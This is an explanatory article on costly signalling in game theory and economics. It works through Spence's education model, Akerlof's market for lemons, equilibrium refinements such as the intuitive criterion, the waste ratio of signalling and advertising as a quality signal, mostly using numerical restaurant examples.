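# Costly signalling by a mechanism designer: when wasteful spending shows quality and when it deceives

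## What a costly signal is, and who sends it

In economics, a costly signal is a visible expense from which other people draw conclusions about something they cannot see. The theory is part of the study of markets in which one side knows more than the other, such as when a seller knows the condition of a used car or a borrower knows how likely repayment is. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) traces that field to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics.

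Often the party that spends also sets the terms of the exchange. A bank sets the interest it pays on deposits, an auction house writes the rules of the sale, and a charity chooses how people can donate. Game theorists call whoever sets such rules a mechanism designer, or designer for short. The participants are the depositors, bidders, donors or buyers who look at the offer and decide whether to take part.

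Some of what designers spend does not improve what they offer. A bank may line its hall with marble, which does not make its loans any sounder, or a charity may pay a famous singer to front its appeal, which does not improve its work. Economists call this money burning, or dissipative spending. Depositors and donors may still trust the offer more after seeing it, but it is not obvious that they should, since a designer with a poor offer can buy marble too.

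### Why words are not enough

Telling people that the offer is good would cost the designer less. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) examines when such costless statements carry information. In its example, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm wants to match the job to her ability. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can take her word. In another version, the demanding job pays better and the firm can hardly monitor performance, so a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and only 1 from the other. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

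Costless statements can work in markets where interests line up. In *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2021) ran an experiment in an online labour market where employers stated what sort of worker they wanted, and job-seekers were shown only some employers' statements. Job-seekers who saw the statements aimed their applications at the right type of employer and adjusted their wage bids, and the matches improved. An employer who wants an inexpensive beginner gains little by attracting experts. Honesty about quality is harder to sustain because, as Spence (2001) observed in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, incentives typically align only imperfectly where buyers struggle to detect differences in quality. A shaky bank, for example, wants deposits just as a sound one does, so it too will call itself sound.

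Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when buyers can neither see quality nor rely on the seller's word. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Suppose used cars vary in quality evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so buyers refuse. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so buyers refuse again. As a result, no cars are sold. Akerlof counted this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

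Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A guarantee is easy to understand as a signal, because it costs the seller of a bad car more and pays the buyer if the car breaks down. Money burning doesn't compensate the buyer in this way. If the bank fails, its depositors get little or nothing from the marble.

### The signalling game

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) sets out the standard game, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The game has four steps when the sender is a designer.

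1. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws the designer's *type*. A type is what a player privately knows about itself, in this case whether its offer is good or poor. Everyone knows the odds.
2. The designer, knowing its type, chooses how much to spend in full view.
3. The participants see the spending but not the type, and revise their *belief*, the probability they attach to the offer being good.
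4. The participants decide whether to take part, or how much to pay, and the game ends.

In general, each side's payoff may depend on the type, the spending and the final decision. Money burning is the special case in which the spending costs the designer and can affect the participants only through what they infer from it.

The inference follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Take 100 designers, of whom 40 have good offers and 60 have poor ones. Before seeing any spending, a participant should put the chance of a good offer at 40%. Suppose all 40 good designers build in marble, and so do a quarter of the poor ones, which makes 15. Of the 55 marble buildings, 40 belong to good designers:

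P(good | marble) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The estimated probability that the designer is good rises from 40% to about 73% if the building is marble, and falls to zero if it is plain, since every good designer in this example uses marble.

Designers may not keep behaving this way unless their behaviour is part of an *equilibrium*, a pattern of play that no player has a reason to abandon. The standard version for these games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which a 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare defines by three conditions. Each type of designer spends the amount that serves it best, given how participants will respond. Participants respond in the way that serves them best, given their beliefs. After seeing any amount that some type actually spends, participants update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

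In a *separating equilibrium*, good and poor types act differently. If all 40 good designers build in marble and none of the 60 poor ones do, marble proves that an offer is good. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike. Either everybody builds in marble or nobody does, and participants still put the chance of a good offer at 40%. The example with 15 imitators is *partial pooling*, where the signal is informative but sometimes misleading. It can last only if poor designers do equally well with marble and plain brick, since otherwise they would all choose the better option. Participants know that about 27% of marble buildings house poor offers, but they can't tell which ones.

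Bayes' rule doesn't determine what participants should infer from an amount that nobody spends, and much of the theory's difficulty comes from this gap. For example, if participants would take a plain office as proof of a poor offer, every bank may build a grand one, and participants then never see a sound bank in a plain office, which would correct their belief. Different beliefs about the amounts that nobody spends support different equilibria, so a single game often has many. Game theorists have proposed further conditions for discarding the less plausible ones.

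### Spence's two groups of workers

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) introduced the modern form of the idea that spending can convey information even when it produces nothing else. In it, job applicants use education as a signal to employers. Spence assumed, for the sake of argument, that education adds nothing to what a worker can produce. Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Getting *y* units of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

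Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1, and sets wages accordingly. Everyone will then choose either 0 or 1.5 units, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage.

| | Pay with no education | Pay minus cost with 1.5 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | none |
| Group II | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1.5 units |

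The employer finds that every educated worker produces 2 and every uneducated one produces 1, which confirms the employer's beliefs. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming and used them to define an equilibrium. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, but a threshold of 1.9 uses up more of Group II's resources than one of 1.1.

The sorting may leave everybody worse off. If the groups are equally large and there is no education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5 units of education, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps 1.25 after the cost of education. A Group II worker can't do better by skipping education, because the employer would assume they belonged to Group I. The abler workers in Group II do gain from sorting if there are few enough of them. If they were only a fifth of the workforce, the average wage without education would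 be 1.2, which is less than 1.25.

Pooling is also possible with the same workers and costs. Suppose again that the groups are equal in size, and that the employer treats a lack of education as no evidence either way and pays uneducated workers 1.5. A Group II worker who got 1.5 units of education would end up with only 1.25 after paying for it, so nobody gets educated and the employer never sees evidence against this view. Spence also found equilibria in which everyone gets a small amount of education because going without would look bad, even though the employer learns nothing from it. This can happen even when education costs both groups the same.

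Separation requires signalling to cost the more productive group less, which Spence called the critical assumption. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and education could never be informative. But lower costs for the more productive group are not sufficient. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit would fail to set Group II apart, and three would cost Group II more than it gained from the higher wage.

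This is a problem for marble as a signal, because marble costs a good bank and a poor bank the same. It can separate them only if they differ in some other way, for instance in how much each gains from the same increase in trust.

Two of Spence's side remarks apply more easily to designers. The first is that a worker need not think of education as a signal. Similarly, a bank's directors may buy marble just because they like it, and the marble is still informative if the directors of good banks buy it more often. The second is that a signal can have some use of its own, though Spence warned that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will acquire a lot of it and it may stop distinguishing between workers. An expense that plainly improves the offer is worthwhile for good and poor designers alike, which is why economists interested in signalling focus so much on waste.

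Thorstein Veblen described conspicuous consumption, spending that displays wealth, in 1899. Phillip Nelson's work on advertising is a closer precursor for signalling by sellers. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) drew on it for a model in which advertising without direct content can signal the quality of an experience good, one that buyers can judge only by using it.

### Designers as senders

Unlike designers, Spence's applicants do not set the terms, since the employer decides what each level of education will earn. Kreps and Sobel describe a variant closer to the designer's position, in which the seller of a used car sets both the length of the warranty and the price, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The warranty and price together may reveal what the seller knows. Theorists call a designer in this position an *informed principal*.

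Applicants also enter the market rarely. Spence restricted the analysis to senders who appear too seldom to invest in a reputation for honest signalling, and treated the cost of the signal as a substitute for that reputation. A one-off charity appeal may be such a sender. A bank or an auction house usually hopes to stay in business, and its customers can punish it by staying away, as Akerlof noted of brand names. Its customers can therefore rely on its reputation as well as its spending on marble, and it can be hard to tell which they are relying on.

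What a designer's spending can reveal also depends on what the designer knows. If a bank knows the state of its own loans and builds in marble, it is signalling in the strict sense, and the four-step game applies directly.

A signalling game, as Kreps and Sobel define it, starts with a sender who knows something the receiver does not. A publisher who pays for a grand launch of a first novel may not be such a sender, because the publisher may know no better than anyone else whether readers will like the book. If so, the launch cannot reveal the book's quality. At most it reveals the publisher's guess, or how much money the publisher can afford to lose.

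A designer can also lack information about the participants and make *them* bear a cost, which is called *screening*. The classic case is Rothschild and Stiglitz's 1976 model of insurance. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains it, insurers cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones, so they offer two contracts. One gives full cover at a high premium, and the other has a lower premium but leaves the customer to pay part of any loss. That uncovered part is just large enough to deter high-risk customers, so they choose full cover and low-risk customers choose the cheaper contract.

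The two situations are easy to confuse, partly because Stiglitz used the word "screening" in 1975 for what economists now call signalling. But the order of moves changes the results. Spence's model has pooling equilibria, while Rothschild and Stiglitz's has none, because a rival insurer could always attract the low-risk customers away from a common contract by offering one designed for them. Kreps and Sobel attribute the contradictory findings of the early literature to unstated differences of this sort in how authors set up the game.

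A designer can send a costly signal and also require one from participants. An auction house that knows its paintings well but knows little about its bidders may print a lavish catalogue and require a deposit from bidders. Any evidence the catalogue provides is about the paintings. The deposit shows the house which bidders are serious, but gives them no information about what they are buying.

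## When spending separates good from poor

A lavish auction catalogue is evidence of good paintings only if a house with poor paintings would not print one like it. This puts two limits on what the catalogue costs. If it costs less than a poor house would gain by passing for a good one, the poor house will print it too. If it costs more than a good house gains when bidders recognise it as good, nobody will print it. Theorists call these limits incentive constraints, and they apply to any luxury:

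poor designer's gain from trust ≤ cost of the luxury ≤ good designer's gain from trust

A designer's gain from trust is what it earns when participants think its offer is good, minus what it earns when they think it is poor.

If both designers gain the same amount, only one cost satisfies both constraints, and at that cost both are indifferent between buying the luxury and not buying it, so spending can't strictly separate them. Marble costs every bank the same, so it works as a signal only if trust is worth more to a good bank than to a poor one.

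### A hundred visitors

Trust may be worth more to a good designer because its customers come back. Milgrom and Roberts built their model of advertising on this idea. In the model, advertising brings in first sales, which are worth more to a high-quality producer because more repeat sales follow (summarised in Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008, *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*).

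Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer is a restaurant. Each visit costs the visitor 1, and serving it costs the restaurant nothing. The restaurant draws 100 first visits if people trust it and 20 if they distrust it. Visitors return once if the restaurant is good and never if it is poor.

| | Earnings if trusted | Earnings if distrusted | Gain from trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good restaurant | 100 × 2 = 200 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 160 |
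| Poor restaurant | 100 × 1 = 100 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 80 |

Any luxury that costs between 80 and 160 separates good restaurants from poor ones. If a chandelier costs 100, a good restaurant that buys it ends up with 200 − 100 = 100, compared with 40 if it stays plain. A poor restaurant that buys it ends up with nothing, compared with 20 if it stays plain. Only good restaurants buy chandeliers, so visitors are right to treat one as a sign of quality, even though it doesn't improve the food.

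Without return visits, spending no longer separates good restaurants from poor ones. A motorway restaurant whose customers never pass that way again gains 80 from trust whether it is good or poor.

The advantage also shrinks if good food costs more to make. Suppose each visit costs the good restaurant *c* to serve, while the poor one still serves for nothing. The good restaurant keeps 1 − *c* from each visit, so its gain from trust is 160(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.25 the gain is 120, and only luxuries that cost between 80 and 120 still separate good from poor. At *c* = 0.5 the gain is 80, the same as the poor restaurant's. Above that, the poor restaurant gains more from trust than the good one. At *c* = 0.6 the good restaurant gains only 64, so it would refuse a chandelier costing 70, while the poor restaurant would buy one if chandeliers earned trust. But visitors would then have no reason to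 trust chandeliers, so neither restaurant would buy one.

When visitors return more often, the good restaurant can bear a higher cost of quality and still gain more than the poor one. If each visitor to the good restaurant returns *r* times, its gain is 80(1 + *r*)(1 − *c*), which exceeds the poor restaurant's 80 as long as *c* is below *r*/(1 + *r*). With four return visits, serving must cost less than 0.8 of the price. Good designers therefore have a reason to outspend poor ones only where the extra business outweighs the extra cost of being good. The example also fixes the price of a visit at 1. A restaurant that could change its price would have a second signal.

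### The single-crossing condition

With *c* = 0, a first visitor is worth 2 to the good restaurant and 1 to the poor one. To recover 10 spent on decoration, the good restaurant needs 5 more first visitors and the poor one needs 10. The *single-crossing condition* generalises this difference by requiring that good types always be willing to pay more than poor types for the same improvement in how participants see them.

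The name comes from a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and first visits on the vertical. For each restaurant, a line connects combinations that it likes equally well. Both lines slope upwards because more visitors have to make up for more spending. The poor restaurant's line is twice as steep, so the two lines can cross only once.

Kreps and Sobel state the condition for any number of types. If a type likes a costlier signal and the response it brings at least as much as a cheaper signal and its response, then every better type must strictly prefer the costlier one. In equilibrium, a better type therefore never signals less than a worse one, although both may signal the same amount.

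Single crossing does not always hold, though economists often assume it. Kreps and Sobel point out that it can fail in models of a firm that sets a low price to keep a rival out of its market, and that it is not a natural assumption in models of litigation. It also fails for the restaurants when *c* is above one half.

### Many equilibria

The constraints allow any luxury spending between 80 and 160, and each amount can be an equilibrium. If visitors trust only restaurants that spend at least 150, good restaurants will spend 150, because that leaves them with 50, compared with 40 if they stay plain.

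Pooling is also possible. Suppose first visits rise linearly with visitors' confidence that a restaurant is good, from 20 when they are sure it is poor to 100 when they are sure it is good. If 40% of restaurants are good and visitors can't tell which, each draws 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52 first visits. In one equilibrium, nobody buys luxuries because visitors would draw no conclusion from them. In another, every restaurant spends 30 because visitors would assume a plain one was poor. A poor restaurant then ends up with 52 − 30 = 22, slightly more than the 20 it would get by staying plain. Partial pooling can also occur. These equilibria depend on different visitor beliefs about a restaurant that spends an unexpected amount.

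Economists usually focus on the separating equilibrium with the least spending, which they often name after Riley, who wrote *Informational Equilibrium* (1979). In the example, the good restaurant spends exactly 80 and ends up with 120. The poor restaurant would do equally well by imitating it, but we assume by convention that it does not. The poor restaurant ends up with 20 in every separating equilibrium, so this one is the best for the good restaurant and no worse for the poor one.

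Riley arrived at this outcome by considering competition among buyers. *Silver Signals* (Riley 2001) explains that a buyer might try to profit from a new offer that attracts both good and poor sellers. Other buyers could then lure the good sellers away with offers of their own, leaving the first buyer with the poor ones and a loss. Only when the existing offers are the least-cost separating ones can no buyer expect to profit by making a new offer, once it allows for such responses.

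### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, reached the same outcome, for two types, by restricting those beliefs. Their *intuitive criterion* tests an equilibrium by considering an amount that nobody spends in it:

1. Find the types that could do at least as well as in the equilibrium by spending this amount, if participants responded as favourably as they reasonably could. Participants who see the amount should rule out all other types.
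2. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by spending the amount, the equilibrium fails.

In one equilibrium, good restaurants spend 120 and are left with 80, while poor ones spend nothing and get 20. If a restaurant spent 90, visitors should conclude that it is good, because a poor restaurant that spent 90 would end up with only 10 even if everyone believed it was good. But a good restaurant could then spend 90 instead of 120 and end up with 110, so the equilibrium fails. The same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which good restaurants spend more than 80.

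In the equilibrium where no restaurant spends anything and 40% are good, a poor restaurant earns 52 and a good one 104. A restaurant that spends 60 can't be poor, since a poor one would end up with at most 40, less than the 52 it earns by spending nothing. Once visitors worked this out, a good restaurant would get 140 by spending 60, so it has reason to do so. The other pooling equilibria fail in a similar way, and only the luxury costing 80 survives.

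### The objection from rare poor types

The result under the intuitive criterion is the same however few poor designers there are. Kreps and Sobel consider this perhaps the least appealing part of the theory. If 99% of used cars are good, their owners must still offer long warranties to distinguish their cars from the remaining 1%, whereas they would need no warranties if every car were good.

Suppose 95% of the restaurants are good. If nobody buys luxuries, each draws 96 first visits, so good restaurants earn 192 and poor ones 96. Least-cost separation leaves both far worse off, with 120 and 20. Yet pooling fails the criterion. A restaurant that spends 5 can't be poor, because a poor one would end up with at most 95 instead of 96, while a good one would get 195 instead of 192 once visitors trusted it.

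Joseph Stiglitz objected to this kind of reasoning, and Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets out the objection step by step. In the restaurant example, if spending 5 proves that a restaurant is good, then good restaurants will all spend 5, and visitors should conclude that any restaurant spending nothing is poor. A poor restaurant that spends nothing will therefore earn 20, not 96, so it would much rather spend 5 as well and collect up to 95. Once the poor restaurants do this, spending 5 no longer proves anything. A good restaurant that spends 5 then draws 96 first visits, as before, and ends up with 187, which is less than the 192 it started with, so it had no reason to spend the 5. The criterion changes what visitors believe about spending 5 but not what they believe about spending nothing, and the two beliefs are inconsistent.

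Zeng notes that Cho and Kreps themselves called the intuitive criterion "not completely intuitive". Critics have proposed comparing whole equilibria instead, with participants reading an unexpected action as an attempt to switch to a different equilibrium that some types prefer. Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games*, developed such a test, under which pooling survives when poor types are rare. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, found that this test fitted the choices in their experiment better than the intuitive criterion did.

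In games that satisfy single crossing and some related conditions, Zeng's own rule selects the equilibrium that gives the best type its highest payoff. A good restaurant that separates keeps half of its 160 gain from trust and burns the rest. If it pools, it keeps a share of the 160 equal to the proportion of restaurants that are good. The rule therefore selects separation if fewer than half of the restaurants are good, and pooling otherwise.

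There are also arguments on the other side. In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, Eső and Schummer (2009) find that in a standard class of signalling games, only the least-cost outcome withstands actions that participants could attribute unambiguously to one set of types. In *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) describes work by Clark and Fudenberg in which players learn from experience what unusual signals mean. Senders try out every signal while learning, so Stiglitz's objection does not apply. The resulting test is at least as strict as the intuitive criterion.

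In a 2001 survey, Riley endorses the intuitive criterion but sees no good way to accept it without also accepting a stricter test by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, which lets participants attribute an unexpected action to several types at once. When poor types are rare enough, no equilibrium passes that test. Riley concludes that a credible equilibrium does not always exist, and that single crossing alone doesn't guarantee one. The cost of signalling also has to fall fast enough as quality rises.

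This disagreement matters for designers in markets where poor offers are rare. If only one bank in a hundred is unsound, the intuitive criterion implies that the other 99 will all pay for marble, while the rival tests allow an outcome in which none of them does.

### More than two grades of quality

Restaurants are rarely just good or poor. Suppose visitors return once to a middling restaurant and twice to an excellent one. If visitors know each restaurant's quality, a poor one draws 20 first visits, a middling one 60 and an excellent one 100.

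In the least-cost outcome, each grade of restaurant now spends a different amount. Visitors will recognise the poor restaurant whatever it does, so it spends nothing. The middling restaurant must spend what the poor one would gain by passing for middling, which is 60 − 20 = 40. A middling restaurant would gain 40 more first visits by passing for excellent, each worth 2 to it, so the excellent restaurant must spend 80 more than the middling one.

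| | Visits per first visitor | First visits | Luxury | Earnings after luxury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Middling | 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Excellent | 3 | 100 | 120 | 180 |

Wolitzky explains why the intuitive criterion is often too weak to select this outcome when there are three or more types. Visitors can rule out the poor restaurant only if the outlay would be too expensive for it even if they then thought it excellent. But a middling restaurant that makes the same outlay can count only on being thought middling, which may not be worth the money. Theorists therefore use a stricter test called D1, under which participants rule out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the outlay whenever the first would at least break even. D1 selects the least-cost outcome for any number of types in Spence's game, although Stiglitz's objection applies to it as well.

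As the grades become finer, the steps turn into a smooth schedule. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, let the type θ take any value from 0 upwards. If participants think the designer has type θ̂, it receives a benefit V(θ̂). A signal of size *a* costs it C(*a*, θ), and a higher type pays less for the same increase in the signal. The task is to find the schedule A(θ), the signal each type sends.

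Suppose a designer of type θ poses as a slightly better one. Its benefit rises at the rate V′(θ). It must also enlarge its signal at the rate A′(θ), and each extra unit of signal costs it C*ₐ*, the marginal cost. If the benefit rose faster than the cost, the designer would pose as better than it is. If the cost rose faster, it would cut back. In a separating equilibrium the two are therefore equal for every type:

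C*ₐ*(A(θ), θ) × A′(θ) = V′(θ), with A(0) = 0

The starting condition holds because the lowest type has nothing to gain by spending. This differential equation has exactly one solution, so there is only one separating schedule. With two types, the good restaurant could overspend by any amount up to 80. With a continuum, every type has a neighbour only slightly worse than itself, so the schedule leaves no room for overspending.

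Money burning fits into the same framework. Suppose a designer of type θ earns θ from each first visitor and draws θ̂ of them when participants think it is of type θ̂. If it burns *a*, it keeps θθ̂ − *a*. Each unit increase in its perceived type earns it θ, and each unit of money burned costs 1, so A′(θ) = θ and A(θ) = θ²/2. A designer of type 10 therefore burns 50, earns 100 and keeps 50. It would keep only 48 if it posed as type 12 (earning 120 and burning 72) or as type 8 (earning 80 and burning 32).

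### How much of the gain goes up in smoke

The *waste ratio* is the share of a type's private gain from recognition that it spends to get that recognition. The type 10 designer spends half of its gain. So does the good restaurant in the two-type example, which spends 80 to gain 160. If its visitors returned twice instead of once, it would gain 240 from recognition while the luxury still cost 80, so the waste ratio would fall to one third.

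Frankel and Kartik derive a general formula for the continuum of types. They assume that the cost of a signal is D(*a*) × S(θ). D is the *difficulty* of the signal, which is the same for all types, and S is the *strain*, which is lower for better types. They write the benefit as *s* × B(θ), where *s* stands for the stakes. Two elasticities then determine the waste:

- The *benefit elasticity*, β, is the percentage by which the benefit rises when the perceived type rises by 1%.
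- The *strain elasticity*, σ, is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the true type rises by 1%.

If both are constant, B(θ) = θ^β and S(θ) = θ^(−σ).

The formula follows from the differential equation, which now reads D′(A(θ)) × A′(θ) × S(θ) = *s*B′(θ). Dividing by S(θ) and adding up over all types from 0 to θ gives

D(A(θ)) = *s* ∫₀^θ B′(t)/S(t) dt

Multiplying this by S(θ) gives the cost that type θ bears, and dividing that cost by the benefit *s*B(θ) gives the waste ratio:

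W(θ) = [S(θ)/B(θ)] ∫₀^θ B′(t)/S(t) dt

With constant elasticities, the integral equals [β/(β + σ)] × θ^(β + σ), and the factor in front of it is θ^(−(β + σ)). The powers of θ cancel:

W = β/(β + σ)

Every type therefore wastes the same share. A higher β raises that share because each type gains more by posing as a better one, so better types must spend more to distinguish themselves. A higher σ lowers it because better types can spend less to send a signal that worse types would find too expensive.

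In the textbook case, the benefit is θ and the cost is *a*/θ, so both elasticities are 1 and signalling burns half the gain. The money-burning illustration is the same case in different units, because dividing its payoff, θθ̂ − *a*, by θ gives θ̂ − *a*/θ, and dividing by a positive number does not change the designer's preferences. So for a designer that burns money, σ measures how fast the value of each customer rises with quality, and β measures how fast the number of customers rises with reputation.

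Neither the difficulty D nor the stakes *s* appears in the formula. Participants care about a signal only because of what it costs, so if marble doubles in price, banks can prove the same thing with half as much marble and the same total spending. This holds even if the difficulty rises steeply, so that each extra slab costs more than the last. Higher stakes increase spending in proportion to the gain. If trust becomes worth twice as much, each type must spend twice as much to deter the types below it. Frankel and Kartik apply the result to college admissions, where making a test easier or harder for everyone need not reduce the share of the gain that applicants waste. A test that gave abler students a greater relative advantage would reduce it.

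Competition increases waste. Frankel and Kartik consider *N* contestants for a single prize, which goes to the one who appears to have the highest type. If types are spread evenly and σ is 1, the waste ratio is (*N* − 1)/*N*. Ten charities competing this way for one large donor would each waste nine tenths of their expected gain.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The cost must be difficulty times strain. In one of Frankel and Kartik's counterexamples, large signals cost all types nearly the same, and the waste ratio rises from one half towards 1 as the stakes grow. In another, better types have a larger relative advantage in large signals, and the ratio falls from one half towards one third.
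- The elasticities must be constant, or at least in constant proportion to each other, for all types to waste the same share. Otherwise the formula gives only bounds. If β is 2 and σ lies somewhere between 1 and 3, for example, the waste is between 40% and 67%.
- Types must differ in a single dimension, and the equilibrium must separate them fully.

The ratio also does not depend on how common each type is, as long as every type is possible. In the textbook case, designers would waste half their gains even if nearly all of them were excellent, a result that critics of the intuitive criterion find implausible.

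### Comparing separation with pooling

A high waste ratio does not by itself make separation a bad outcome, since the information may be worth more than it costs. Frankel and Kartik examine this in a labour market where employers decide how much to invest in each worker, and where investment pays off more with an abler one. If employers know each worker's type, they can invest the right amount in each. If all workers pool, nobody wastes anything on signalling, but employers have to invest as if everyone were average. Competition passes the whole surplus on to the workers. Writing E for the average over all workers, separation gives the higher total if

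σ/(β + σ) > (E[θ])^β / E[θ^β]

The left side is the share of the surplus that remains after signalling, and the right side is the share that employers can still produce when they know only the average type. In this model β is above 1, and is higher when investment responds more strongly to ability.

As workers differ more, the right side shrinks and the left side stays the same. When β is 2, separation is better if the standard deviation of types, divided by their mean, exceeds √(2/σ). If σ is also 2, the standard deviation must exceed the mean, which is a very wide spread. A higher σ favours separation. A higher β increases the value of knowing who is able, but it also increases the waste. As investment comes to matter less, β falls towards 1 and the right side rises towards 1, so pooling is better. Spence's original example resembles this limit, because employers there use the information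 only to set wages.

The comparison assumes that workers gain as much from recognition as society gains from the information. A designer's private gain can be larger than the gain to society. If the visitors attracted by the chandelier would otherwise have eaten just as well next door, the good restaurant gains 160 at its neighbours' expense, and the money spent on the chandelier is a net loss to society.

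## Models of a seller who can also choose the price

The restaurants so far charged 1 for every visit, so a good one could prove its quality only by burning money. Most sellers can also change their prices, and buyers may infer quality from the price too. Economists worked out how the two signals combine during a long debate about advertising, which began with the question of why sellers of good products might advertise more than sellers of poor ones.

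### Nelson and his critics

Phillip Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gave three reasons, which Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, lays out:

- Efficient firms gain most from extra demand. They advertise heavily, charge little and offer good quality, so buyers can expect a good deal from a firm that advertises.
- Advertising reminds people of products they have tried. More of them will buy again if they liked the product, so the reminder is worth more to a good seller.
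- Firms aim their advertising at the people who will value the product most, so even an advertisement with no content is some evidence that the product suits its audience.

Later models of repeat business, including the restaurant example, leave out the reminding.

Richard Schmalensee replied in 1978 that good products often cost more to make. If all sellers charge the same price, the seller of a poor product then earns more on each sale and may gain more from a new customer, as the poor restaurant did when good food cost more than half the price of a visit. In Schmalensee's model, sellers of poor products advertise more than sellers of good ones if the difference in cost is large enough. Schmalensee acknowledged as a weakness that buyers in the model respond to advertising even though most of it comes from sellers of poor products.

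In Kihlstrom and Riordan's 1984 model, buyers correctly infer quality from advertising. Each firm is too small to influence prices, but products that buyers believe to be good sell for more than the rest. Advertising works like an entry fee for the high-price market, and only good firms find the fee worth paying.

Whether such a fee exists depends on what happens to a good firm that does not advertise. In one version of the model, buyers eventually learn that its product is good anyway, so advertising only brings the high price forward. In the restaurant example, the good restaurant's later customers would then come with or without a chandelier. The chandelier would bring in only the 80 extra first visits, which are worth 80(1 − *c*) to the good restaurant and 80 to the poor one. If good food cost any more to serve, the poor restaurant would gain more from the chandelier, which could not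 then signal quality. Kihlstrom and Riordan conclude that advertising can signal quality in this version only if good quality raises fixed costs, such as specialised equipment, and not the cost of each unit. In another version, a good firm that does not advertise never becomes known, so it loses more by not advertising. Advertising can then signal quality even if the good firm's unit costs are somewhat higher.

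### A discount in place of a chandelier

Suppose the good restaurant can now choose the price of a first visit and sets it at 0.2. Return visits still cost 1, serving still costs nothing, and a trusted restaurant still draws 100 first visits at this price.

| | Burn 80 and charge 1 | Open at 0.2 and burn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good restaurant earns | 200 − 80 = 120 | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| Poor restaurant would earn by imitating | 100 − 80 = 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
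| First visitors save | 0 | 80 |

A poor restaurant can earn 20 even if no one trusts it, so the discount deters it exactly as the chandelier does. The good restaurant gives up 80 in both cases, but with the discount the money goes to the visitors.

A low price would probably attract extra visitors, which makes the discount even better. Suppose 125 people come at a price of 0.16, and 10 of the extra 25 return at the full price. A poor imitator would still take only 20, while the good restaurant would earn 20 + 110 = 130, so it is hard to see why the good restaurant would ever buy a chandelier. The firms in Kihlstrom and Riordan's model could not offer a discount because the market set their prices, but a seller that sets its own price needs some other reason to spend wastefully.

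### Selling only once

Bagwell's survey shows that a monopolist that sells to each buyer only once has no such reason. The proof uses a technique that Bagwell and Ramey developed for a firm that signals low costs to a possible rival.

Write H for the seller of the good product and L for the seller of the poor one. Their costs per unit are c(H) and c(L). If buyers believe the product is good, they buy D(p) units at price *p*. The seller can also burn an amount A. Let U be what the poor seller earns when buyers recognise it as poor. The good seller chooses *p* and A to maximise

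(p − c(H))D(p) − A

while making sure that imitation would not pay:

(p − c(L))D(p) − A ≤ U

The standard method for such problems is to combine the two expressions into a *Lagrangian*:

ℒ = (p − c(H))D(p) − A + λ[U − (p − c(L))D(p) + A]

The multiplier λ is the cost to the good seller of reducing an imitator's profit by 1. Burning one more unit of money changes ℒ by λ − 1, because it costs the good seller 1 and takes 1 from an imitator, which is worth λ. Burning is therefore worthwhile only if λ reaches 1, which means the seller has no cheaper way to deter imitation.

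If the two sellers have different production costs, changing the price costs the good seller less than burning money. At the best price, λ equals the good seller's loss from a small further change in price divided by an imitator's loss from the same change. If the good product costs more to make, the good seller should raise its price. Both sellers would lose customers, but the good seller would lose less profit on each because its production cost is higher. If the good product costs less to make, the good seller should cut its price, since it earns more on each extra sale. In both cases λ is below 1, so the best amount to burn is zero. If production costs are equal, the two sellers' profits are identical at every price, and neither price nor waste can separate them.

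Two motorway restaurants, one good and one poor, have visitors who never return. Serving a visitor costs the good one 0.5 and the poor one nothing. A trusted restaurant draws 200 − 100*p* visitors at price *p*, which is 100 at a price of 1, as before. A distrusted one draws 20 visitors at any price up to 1 and none above that, so it earns at most 20 if it is poor and 10 if it is good.

If visitors could see quality, the good restaurant would charge 1.25, serve 75 people and earn 56.25. But a poor restaurant that passed for good at that price would take in 93.75. To deter the imitation by waste alone, the good restaurant would have to waste 73.75, which is more than it earns.

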